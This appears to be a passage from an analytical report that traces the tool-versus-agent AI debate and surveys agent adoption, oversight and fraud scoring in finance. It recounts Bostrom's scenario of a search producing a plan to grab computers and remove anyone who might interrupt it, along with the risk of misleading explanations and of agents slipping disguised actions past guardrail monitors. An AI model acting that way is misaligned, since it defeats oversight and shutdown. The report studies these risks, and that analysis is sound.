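The debate grew out of Holden Karnofsky's evaluation of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that worked on making future AI safe. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected to the institute's assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an agent with a goal. By AGI, he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way.

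His alternative, "tool AI", differs from an agent in one instruction. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but the driver can ignore it. Programmers can separate calculating from executing in nearly all software, so he thought a tool should be the "default picture" of AGI too.

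Karnofsky expected the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what to collect next, and that people could gradually stop reviewing those recommendations as they proved safe. He also thought somebody might build an agent to gain power ahead of rivals. In his view, that called for security measures against such people, because they would ignore any theory of how to give AI friendly goals.

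Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the following month. He thought the display step hid much of the difficulty. A chess program chooses a move by searching billions of positions, far more than anyone can read, so something has to select what the user sees. If the programmers score explanations by the results they lead to, the program may favour a misleading one. People also can't check some answers. A biologist, for example, can't tell from a DNA sequence alone that the resulting protein will cure a disease. Yudkowsky disputed the claim about ordinary software as well. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Software leaves decisions to people mainly where their input is worth the time and effort.

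Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared several AI designs, including tools and oracles, which only answer questions. He warned that a tool able to solve hard problems would need a powerful search process, and that a wide enough search could turn up a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. If the software carried out that plan as part of its search, it would do harm before displaying any result. He concluded that it might be better to design the system openly as an agent, so that programmers could see the criteria behind its output. He also saw a risk in an oracle that worked perfectly, because it would give power to whoever controlled it.

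*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI has a hidden plan. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best way to use all their resources, including the AI itself, the best plan may be to run the AI as an agent. A person who follows that advice turns the tool into an agent themselves.

### Gwern's economic argument

In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents even if tools were safer. The essay gives an economic argument with three premises and a separate argument about learning.

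**People want results more than advice.** A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive. Some evidence for this predates language models. According to Gwern, a YouTube researcher said in 2019 that switching from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning had produced the site's largest launch improvement in two years. Language models went from tools to agents quickly. AutoGPT appeared four months after ChatGPT, and the main wave of commercial agents followed in 2024 and 2025. But people also want a lot of advice, as Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT conversations showed.

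**A person in the process limits its speed.** This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original time taken by the human step, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose an employee spends 27 minutes gathering evidence on a card dispute and 3 minutes deciding. An agent that gathers the evidence in 1 minute makes the whole job 7.5 times faster. If the employee still needed 3 minutes to decide, the job could be at most 10 times faster, even if gathering took no time.

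The arithmetic is right, but firms also have to consider how much money review saves. At 40 dollars an hour, those 3 minutes of review cost 2 dollars. If the agent wrongly refunds 180 dollars in 1% of cases, a review that catches every error saves 1.80 dollars per case, which is less than it costs. For payments of 5,000 dollars with the same error rate, it saves 50 dollars. The time saved therefore gives firms a reason to drop review of small, frequent actions first, and a much weaker reason to drop it for large ones.

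**As AI improves, the person adds less and eventually gets in the way.** Gwern's evidence is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, were increasingly deciding games. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so players soon found out whether the human was helping. Most office work has no such test, and in late 2026 the leading models still fell short of what Epoch AI expected of an employee, so this premise is undecided for that kind of work.

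Gwern predicted that buyers would prefer agents unless agents were considerably worse, and listed regulation and fear of rare disasters among the things that might slow adoption. Agents have been considerably worse at long tasks that have to be right nearly every time. So the prediction was right about the shift toward agents, but it is too early to say how much work people will still do with tools.

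### Gwern's argument about learning

The second argument is for a stronger claim, that an agent with enough training should never do worse than a tool and will do better wherever acting helps. The agent can always copy the tool by doing nothing except answering. Gwern counts many things as actions, including choosing which parts of an input to process, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, which experiments to run and even how to design the next network.

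A system that chooses its own examples can learn from far less data. If every borrower above some unknown score repays and every borrower below it defaults, locating that score to within one part in a thousand takes roughly 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers. A system that picks each borrower can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs about 10. Real borrowers don't divide this cleanly, and each example is a loan that the lender may lose. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

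Early language models were evidence against this argument. GPT-3 learned by predicting a fixed collection of text that it had no part in choosing, yet it was more general than any agent that reinforcement learning had produced. In the forum discussion started by West's *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), JP Addison wrote that he would have expected this much capability to require agency. Gwern also expected architectures designed by AI to beat those designed by people, but most leading language models still use versions of the transformer, which people designed in 2017.

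Gwern later added that a model trained on human text learns to imitate agents, because people wrote the text to pursue their own goals. This helps explain why language models were so easy to turn into agents. But it also means dropping part of Gwern's original claim, because a system can learn this way without ever acting.

Evidence from 2024 onwards supports Gwern more than earlier evidence did. Reasoning models spend more computation on harder problems, and the reinforcement learning behind today's coding agents added something that prediction alone had not.

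Still, the learning argument doesn't show that deployed systems have to act unsupervised. Attention and adaptive computation change nothing outside the computer, so a system with both can be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Developers can also train a system by letting it act in a simulation and then use it only for advice. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a member of DeepMind's team placed its stones on the board. Agent-like training may well produce the best models, but we need the economic argument to explain why companies let those models issue refunds.

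Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a tool. Drivers who follow its routes change the traffic it measures, and Google presumably tests different versions to increase use. Over many rounds of this, the service may be optimising its recommendations for its own popularity, as a video recommender does. This is speculation about Google's methods, but it shows a weakness in Karnofsky's definition, because he considered one answer to one driver and the effect Gwern describes appears only across millions of answers.

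### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that AI would become extremely capable but doubted that this required one general agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing set of systems that together could do whatever an AGI could do. Each would have a bounded task, and some would develop new services. Some would be agents, built as products for particular jobs. He argued that a single agent with broad goals would be harder to build and control and would offer no compelling extra value.

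The report predicts that somebody will build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. It also says there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and mentions programs that pursue money without limit as an especially difficult case.

Drexler assessed his earlier work in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), written after GPT-4 came out. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but one general technology now translated, wrote code and answered medical questions. He wrote that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that putting everything into one system would be too complex. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

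Drexler's description of the finished products has held up much better. The refund agent in this report is a bounded service, with a narrow job, a few tools and a spending limit. Anthropic's orchestrator-workers pattern builds a larger service from limited ones. Drexler also predicted that AI systems would mostly learn centrally, as self-driving cars do when a manufacturer pools data from the whole fleet, rather than each learning from its own experience. Agents that save notes are a partial exception, but developers still do nearly all the training centrally and distribute copies.

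The bounds on a language-model agent come from a different source than those in Drexler's 2019 picture. A translation program of that time couldn't issue a refund however badly someone configured it. The model inside a refund agent could also write malware or impersonate a customer, and only its training, instructions and permissions prevent it from doing so. A bank using such an agent gets the safety Drexler described only to the extent that its scaffold enforces it, and the service is no longer bounded if an employee grants the agent one permission too many.

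His claim that general agents offer no compelling value looks wrong as a forecast of demand, since companies now sell agents that take on almost any computer task. Whether society needs them is still an open question, because nobody has shown that one broad agent does a bank's work better than a dozen narrow ones built on the same model.

### How the earlier predictions fared

| Author | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
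|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AI would display answers by default and leave the action to people | Right about the first chat assistants, wrong about what developers built next |
| Karnofsky | Users would be able to see how a tool scored its options | Mostly wrong, because a language model has no readable list of scored options |
| Yudkowsky | Getting an honest, checkable explanation would be a hard problem in itself | Right so far |
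| Yudkowsky | Most software would act without asking | Right about software in general, and increasingly about AI |
| Bostrom | Special-purpose programs could not cover all useful tasks | Right, as the spread of general models suggests |
| Bostrom | A tool's own search could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended | Undecided, partly because developers built agents on purpose first |

The critics of tool AI were too pessimistic on one point. They often imagined a machine that follows an instruction literally, with disastrous results. A reply in the LessWrong version of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* observes that GPT-4 generally interpreted requests with common sense. That removes one way for an agent to go wrong, though an agent can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

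### Could developers have stopped at tools?

Once companies sold access to capable models, anyone who could program could run one in a loop, and a single developer made AutoGPT. But useful agents arrived only after a few companies had trained models specifically for tool use and long tasks. That training was expensive and deliberate, and the companies could have done it later or for fewer uses.

In West's discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in April 2023 that the world was heading for agents by default and that preventing them would take coordination. He said he would count himself very wrong if, five years on and without a coordinated slowdown to explain it, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, couldn't take long series of actions on their own and couldn't learn while in use. Agents already take long series of actions, so his forecast has met that test well before the deadline,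 even though most models don't update their parameters in use. No government or group of leading companies seriously tried to limit language models to giving answers between 2022 and 2025, so it is unknown whether coordination could have worked.

People who think the move was inevitable give two reasons, both of which appear in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first is that laboratories build agents because users want them. The second is that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever the engineers intend. Laws or liability could change the commercial incentive. If the second claim is true, removing a finished model's access to tools wouldn't remove the drive that training had produced. GPT-3's record suggests that capability can grow a long way without much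 drive, but its developers hadn't trained it on long tasks.

### The dispute since 2025

The most developed proposal for a non-agentic path is "Scientist AI", from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, also founded a nonprofit called LawZero that year to develop it. The proposed system has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. In simplified form:

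P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The sum runs over all the theories. Take the question of whether a refund would be a mistake:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that the refund is a mistake | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| The customer forgot the purchase | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| The customer is lying | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

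The total is about 0.29. A system that relied on the likeliest theory alone would put the risk at 1%.

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block it if that probability is above a set limit. The guardrail role may be its best chance of wide adoption, because it would let people use agents with less risk instead of competing with them.

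One difficulty is that nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum, and the approximation could fail in just the unusual cases where a guardrail matters most. Another is that the short loop that turns a chat model into an agent would do the same to Scientist AI, so its safety depends partly on who has access to it. RobertM, a commenter in West's discussion, drew a stronger conclusion about tools in general, arguing that if an AI can produce plans that reliably change the world, it hardly matters whether the AI or a person carries them out. That goes too far for ordinary uses, where an employee can reject a bad refund, but it is a fair worry about plans that no employee can evaluate.

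Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face focus more on how much control people give a system than on how it works inside. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks systems by that control, from a model that has no influence on what the program does next to one that writes and runs its own code without predefined limits. They argue that each transfer of control increases the risks to people. They oppose developing systems at the highest level but accept that more limited agents can be useful.

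It is hard to say where that last level begins. Coding agents already write and run new code, usually within limits that a developer has set. The proposal would rule out some of the most widely used agents if it covers any agent that runs new code, but few of the products that companies openly sell if it covers only agents without limits. The argument is most persuasive for serious actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, and weaker for edits to a copy of a program.

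Economists have long studied why people delegate. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to make a decision from actual control over it. A manager with too little time or information tends to approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate gains control even though the manager keeps the right to decide. Formally delegating the decision can be better for both if their interests are close enough. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could greatly reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and making deals.

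This research helps explain the appeal of agents, but it also gives a reason not to rely on human approval as a safeguard. An employee who has 3 minutes per case and none of the agent's evidence has only formal authority. But the case for delegating openly depends on shared interests, or on incentives that align them. A bank can promote or dismiss an employee, but it has no equally well-tested way to align a language model.

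### What would show that a non-agentic path can compete?

A fair trial would give two teams the same work and budget. One team would use an agent, and the other would use an advisory system whose recommendations employees carry out. The trial should measure correctly completed cases per dollar and count serious errors separately. Serious errors are rare, so the trial would have to cover thousands of cases.

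How much human review slows work depends heavily on the field. A day of review adds about 5% to a three-week laboratory experiment, but a one-minute review makes a ten-second software test take seven times as long. Advisory systems are therefore most likely to compete with agents in sciences with slow experiments and least likely to in programming, where agents have advanced furthest. Results from coding alone would make the non-agentic path look weaker than it is.

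For Scientist AI, the evidence would have to come from a working system. The system would need to keep up with agents on scientific questions as both received more computation, without the training on long tasks that has improved agents since 2024. As a guardrail, it would need to give accurate probabilities of harm for actions unlike any in its training data, including actions that an agent had disguised, and it would have to do so without blocking so much harmless work that companies switched it off.

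## Have language models and agents replaced predictive systems?

Firms have mostly kept their predictive systems and added language models and agents alongside them. The predictive systems are also changing, as some banks and platforms now train large models on payment or viewing histories, using methods borrowed from language models. Agents have spread quickly in finance, but very few of them can move money or approve a customer without a person involved.

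### Language models against decision trees

The gradient-boosted decision tree is the method a language model has to beat on credit files. A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower's debts exceed 40% of her income. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, training each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

Each tree raises or lowers the log-odds of default. Suppose 5% of borrowers default, which gives starting log-odds of −2.94. One tree adds 0.6 for high debts. The next adds 0.9 if the borrower has high debts and recently missed a payment. A borrower with both ends up with log-odds of −1.44, or a 19% risk of default. Unlike a simple scorecard, the second tree counts the missed payment only in combination with high debts.

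*Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) compared XGBoost, a widely used program for building decision trees, with Qwen 2.5, a language model with 72 billion parameters. It also tested a combination that starts from the language model's prediction and trains trees to correct it. The task in one public dataset, Adult, is to predict from census answers whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. In another, Abalone, the task is to predict a shellfish's age from its measurements. A perfect score is 1.

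| Dataset | Training rows | XGBoost | Language model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10 | 0.687 | 0.862 | 0.806 |
| Adult | 100 | 0.848 | 0.862 | 0.873 |
| Abalone | 10 | 0.641 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| Abalone | 100 | 0.778 | 0.765 | 0.788 |
| Abalone | 1,336 | 0.846 | 0.765 | 0.845 |

With 10 rows of data, the language model is far ahead of XGBoost, presumably because its training text already covered such things as how education relates to income. Its score stays the same as more data is added, while XGBoost improves with every batch and overtakes it at about 100 rows on Abalone and 250 on Adult. A large lender is well past that point, with records of hundreds of thousands of loans.

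Stronger language models have come out since this comparison and might keep their lead for longer. But both datasets have been on the public web since the 1990s, so the model tested may have seen them in training, which would inflate its results. The combination looks useful for a lender with a new product and a few dozen past cases, though it no longer adds anything with 1,336 rows.

Credit researchers also find that tree-based models do best. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a random forest and XGBoost predicted credit risk better than every neural network tested, consistent with a decade of earlier comparisons. Those networks were trained for the task and were not language models. The paper attributes the result to the way trees split data at thresholds, which suits fields such as credit grades and debt ratios. In the earlier comparisons, the trees' lead over logistic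 regression was useful but not overwhelming, which may be one reason lenders still use scorecards. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites two medical comparisons, one on COVID-19 deaths, in which older machine-learning methods predicted better than language models.

Cost is another obstacle to using language models on customers' accounts, because a bank has to write out the payments as text and the model has to read all of it for every score. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this expense. Card issuers also need scores quickly, because the customer is waiting at the till.

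Language models are more useful for the parts of a loan application that arrive as text. A lender can use one to turn a borrower's description of the loan's purpose into a risk indicator, then feed that indicator to the trees. It can also use one to explain a score in plain words, but *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* audited whether such explanations matched how the scoring model had worked and found them much less dependable than the scores.

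Tree-based models may face stronger competition from tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of tables instead of on text. Given a new table with some known outcomes, these models predict the missing ones without further training, much as GPT-3 used the examples in its prompt. Credit researchers have started to test them, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reviews the subject. Even if they replace tree-based models, a lender would still get a risk score and have to choose a cut-off.

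### Foundation models trained on payments

A credit file summarises a person's financial history in a few dozen hand-picked fields. Banks also hold a record of each payment, and several companies now train foundation models on these records.

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a family of models at Revolut, a London-based financial technology company. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper by another team on forecasting businesses' cash flow, the largest model has a billion parameters, and the training data covered 24 billion events from 26 million users, or about 920 events per user. The events include app use, trading and messages as well as payments.

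The model is trained to fill in hidden parts of the record. Suppose a customer receives 2,400 pounds on the first of the month, pays 900 in rent on the third and spends 45 at a supermarket on the fourth. If the amount of the second payment is hidden, the model has to estimate it from the other transactions and from earlier months. As with language models, nobody has to label the data. After billions of these exercises, the model can convert any customer's history into a list of numbers that captures much of what distinguishes it from other histories.

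The bank then trains a small model on those numbers for each task. Ostroukhov and colleagues report strong results from a simple linear model on credit scoring, fraud detection and predicting how much a customer will be worth to the company, with further gains from light fine-tuning. The last step is therefore a weighted sum, like the one on Fair, Isaac's printed card. But the card's entries were questions that a clerk could read aloud, while these numbers have no names, so a lender that has to tell an applicant why it refused her can't cite one of them as the reason.

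Revolut produced these results itself, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests because the customer data is private. *Your Spending Needs Attention* notes that the evaluations were offline, meaning they used past records. Only a live trial can show what happens once the scores affect which customers get loans or have their payments blocked.

*CADENCE* also points out a weak result on one of Revolut's tasks, predicting whether a subscription payment would recur the next month. PRAGMA's improvement was modest. Making the model a hundred times larger hardly increased it, and adding a model pretrained on text didn't help. Subscriptions are regular, so there may have been little left to learn. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that larger models will keep improving its scores the way larger language models have kept improving at language.

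Visa, the Brazilian bank Nubank and the fraud-detection company Featurespace have built similar models, some of which predict the next transaction as a language model predicts the next token. In May 2025, the payments company Stripe announced a payments foundation model and said that it had raised detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses from 59% to 97%. In these attacks, thieves try out stolen card numbers with many small purchases. The attacks leave patterns across thousands of payments, so a large gain from a model that processes sequences is plausible. But Stripe sells fraud protection, and the detection rate is hard to judge without knowing what share of legitimate payments the model blocks at the same setting.

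When many tasks rely on one model, its mistakes can affect all of them. If its predictions are wrong for people paid in cash or by several small employers, the same customers could get a poor credit score, more blocked payments and worse offers. Even 24 billion events include no repayment records for applicants the company refused.

### Recommenders that generate the next item

Recommendation is the area where older predictive models have come closest to being replaced. A generative recommender treats a user's history as a sequence of items, such as videos or products, and predicts the next item much as a language model predicts the next word.

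Zhai and colleagues at Meta described a recommendation model with 1.5 trillion parameters in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024). They reported a 12.4% improvement in live tests that randomly assigned users to the new or the old system. Netflix announced in 2025 that it had trained a foundation model on its members' viewing histories and that its many smaller recommenders could use the model's output. The Chinese video company Kuaishou went further with OneRec, a single model that replaces the two stages of a system like YouTube's. Kuaishou reported in 2025 that OneRec handled about a quarter of its recommendation traffic and raised time spent in its main app by 0.54%, or about 20 seconds for someone who watches for an hour a day.

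A randomized live test is better evidence than Revolut's offline results, though here too only the companies have seen the data. The tests mostly measure engagement, however, so the old problem remains that people who watch more are not necessarily more satisfied. These companies have replaced the methods they use to produce rankings, but the output is still a ranking.

### How widely financial firms use agents

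The most detailed recent figures for finance come from a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat customers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

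The 80% figure depends on a broad definition. The survey counted systems that only support a decision, which employees then make and carry out. Some of these systems may search several databases and choose their own steps, which would make them agents in the sense used here. Others are probably chat assistants with access to the firm's documents.

| What firms use agents for | Who takes the action | Share of firms | Approximate number |
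|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | An employee | 80% | 84 |
| Actions within predefined rules | The system, within limits set in advance | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | The system, with approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | The system, with little supervision in real time | 2% | 2 |

Productivity and coding agents were the most common kinds, and firms could report more than one. Only 16% of firms used agents to communicate automatically with customers, and no more than 9% used or planned to use them to start payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers. The refund agent in this report would therefore have been unusual at a British bank in 2026.

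Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. In the 2024 edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models made up 17% of uses. The two categories aren't identical, and The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the questions and the mix of firms also changed. Even if the rise is real, firms could have kept all their predictive models. For example, a bank with 100 systems in 2024, 17 of them based on foundation models, would reach 56% if it kept the other 83 and added 89 generative ones.

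A count of systems also gives equal weight to a fraud model that scores every card payment and an assistant that summarises meetings. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes the industry as accelerating from classical machine learning towards generative and agentic AI. That may be right about where firms are adding systems, but it isn't evidence that they are switching off the old ones.

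The largest firms account for much of the activity. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), ten respondents had 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms considered highly material, meaning most important to their business.

Other surveys give quite different numbers. Cambridge researchers found that 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had gone beyond a pilot (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 2026). In *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon thinks the firms beyond the pilot stage were probably mostly fintech companies with narrow products. Such products have built-in rules and limits that make it easier to trust an agent with repeatable tasks.

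The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would be about 58% of all firms, compared with the 2% in Britain that allow broad autonomy. The gap is much smaller if "autonomy" includes any action within preset rules, which 46% of the British firms allow. A survey that reports autonomy only as yes or no is therefore not much help for judging risk.

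### Large firms, small firms and profits

*The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), asked whether organisations were scaling agents, which requires more than deploying them. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above a billion dollars, 40% said they were, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. McKinsey's 2025 edition defined agents as systems based on foundation models that can act in the real world and carry out several steps. This definition excludes older automation but leaves respondents to judge which systems qualify.

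A company that has scaled an agent in one function may still do most of its work without agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks down the same survey by function, using 1,719 responses from 97 nations collected in May and June 2026. The share scaling agents was highest in IT, at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. It was lowest in manufacturing, at 3%.

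Agents have spread, but the share of McKinsey's respondents who saw any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Some of the benefit may take longer to appear, and companies may find it hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in a year. But a vendor who says that large firms are adopting agents because of proven returns is claiming more than this evidence supports.

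In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues use the much stricter definition described earlier and document each product in depth, including its legal terms, capabilities and safety. The index is a better guide than the surveys to what an agent can do, but it can't show how many firms have given an agent those powers.

### How people supervise agents

Surveys record what managers say their firms allow, but software companies can also observe what users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls by customers' software, along with sessions in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. It defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

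About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures are reassuring, but Claude itself classified each call without seeing the rest of the task. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a developer can usually undo a change. Finance made up no more than a few per cent.

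The share of irreversible actions also understates the risk of a long task. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and they occur independently, an agent that takes 50 steps has about a 33% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In the card dispute described earlier, the agent took only eight steps, and two of them, a payment and a message, could not be undone.

Users of Claude Code supervise less step by step as they gain experience. By default at the time, the program asked for approval before each action. New users switched this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops or somebody stops it.)

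Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Because users interrupt only when they notice something, the data can't show how many mistakes went unnoticed.

People were also less involved in more complex tasks. They were involved in some way in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This is partly because approving each step of a job with hundreds of steps takes too long. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026.

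Anthropic later made an automated check, instead of user approval, the default way to review actions in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate may be too low for developers working on live systems, because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose and Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It is still a poor result for a safeguard that many firms rely on, and the testers did worse as sessions went on.

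### Scores inside agents

The automated check is a classifier that screens tool calls the way a fraud detector screens payments. It receives one action, classifies it as too risky or not, and blocks it or lets it through. It therefore has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

An agent can also request scores from older models, as the refund agent did from the bank's fraud model. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026) studies such combinations for predicting loan defaults, including prompts that contain a classifier's output.

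Connecting the two systems creates a new feedback loop. In the disputed payment, the agent read a score of 0.83, found some supporting evidence and wrote "probable fraud" in the bank's record. If the bank trains its next fraud model on such records, the new model would learn partly from the old model's output, repeated by the agent, as if it were an independent finding. If the old model overestimated fraud at a certain kind of shop, the error would look better supported with each round of training. The bank can reduce this problem by recording who or what supplied each label, and by training only on cases where other evidence, such as a delivery record, settled whether the payment was fraudulent.

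Applicants' agents can also affect scores. A customer's agent could apply to a dozen lenders, or ask one lender for quotes on slightly different loans until an offer improves. People have always been able to do this, but few had the patience. A credit model that treats many enquiries in a short time as a sign of distress would then penalise some careful shoppers.

### Purchases by agents

Fraud detectors learned what is normal from purchases people made. If an agent shops for a customer, some of the signals they use no longer help distinguish fraud from normal purchases.

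| Signal | What it indicated | What changes when an agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and mouse movement | A person or an automated program | An honest purchase can look automated |
| Device and location | Whether the cardholder was probably present | The request may come from a data centre abroad |
| Speed and number of shops visited | Ordinary browsing or a thief testing cards | An agent can compare fifty shops in a minute |
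| Time of day | The customer's habits | An agent may buy at 4 a.m. because the price fell |
| Goods, amount and delivery address | Whether the purchase fits the customer | Mostly still useful, since the goods are for the same person |

Even a small share of purchases by AI agents can make a good fraud signal much less reliable. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a bank flags any purchase made without normal mouse movement. Suppose this rule flags 40% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the honest ones. The bank gets 400 correct alerts and 4,995 false alarms, so about 1 alert in 13 is correct. Now suppose agents make 10% of the honest payments, all without mouse movement. The rule still flags 400 frauds, but it also flags about 104,400 honest payments, so only about 1 alert in 260 is correct.

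The bank could stop using the signal, but then a thief's automated program would be harder to spot. It would do better to identify purchases from legitimate agents and score those separately. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments from agents.

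Payment companies propose to answer these questions with cryptography. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent digitally signs its request, and the shop checks the signature against a published key. A thief's program can't forge the signature without the matching secret key. Each signature is valid only for a particular site and a short time, so a thief who copies one can't use it on another site or after it expires.

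Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within limits the customer has set. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds signed records of what the customer asked for and what the agent put in the basket. If the customer asked for running shoes under 100 dollars and the basket contains a 300-dollar pair, the mismatch is visible before the payment goes through.

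These methods would help with identity and permission, but thieves could respond by attacking an earlier step. Someone who takes over a customer's account can register an agent and approve its purchases, and every later signature will be valid. Checks when a customer first authorises an agent would then matter more than checks at each payment, and the bank's older signals about the customer's device and habits would still be useful for those first checks.

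Signatures also can't show that an agent bought the right thing. Suppose an agent stays within its spending limit but books a non-refundable flight for the wrong day. The customer authorised the agent and no thief was involved, but she will probably dispute the charge. If the bank records this as fraud, its next model will rate purchases from airlines or by agents as riskier. If it records the purchase as legitimate, the data won't include the complaint. Banks need a separate label for such cases and a rule about who pays.

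It is uncertain how soon this will become a large problem. Visa predicted in December 2025 that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, and McKinsey has forecast that agents could handle 3 to 5 trillion dollars of retail spending worldwide by 2030. Visa earns fees on payments and McKinsey advises companies on AI, so both benefit if businesses prepare early. The FCA's *The Mills Review* also predicts that consumers will soon have agents that act for them. The Legal 500 describes activity on a smaller scale. Applications to the FCA's testing programmes rose by about half in a year and included several pilots of payments by agents. Fraud teams will have little data on what a normal agent purchase looks like until agents make many more legitimate purchases.

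## What changes in the risk when the output is an action?

A wrong credit score costs a lender money only once the lender acts on it, whereas an agent that issues a wrong refund has already spent the money. Few financial firms let agents move money yet, so there is little record of losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) starts instead from the arithmetic that banks use for loans. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve System, but they write in their own names and describe the paper as preliminary.

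### From expected loss to expected harm

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost × exposure

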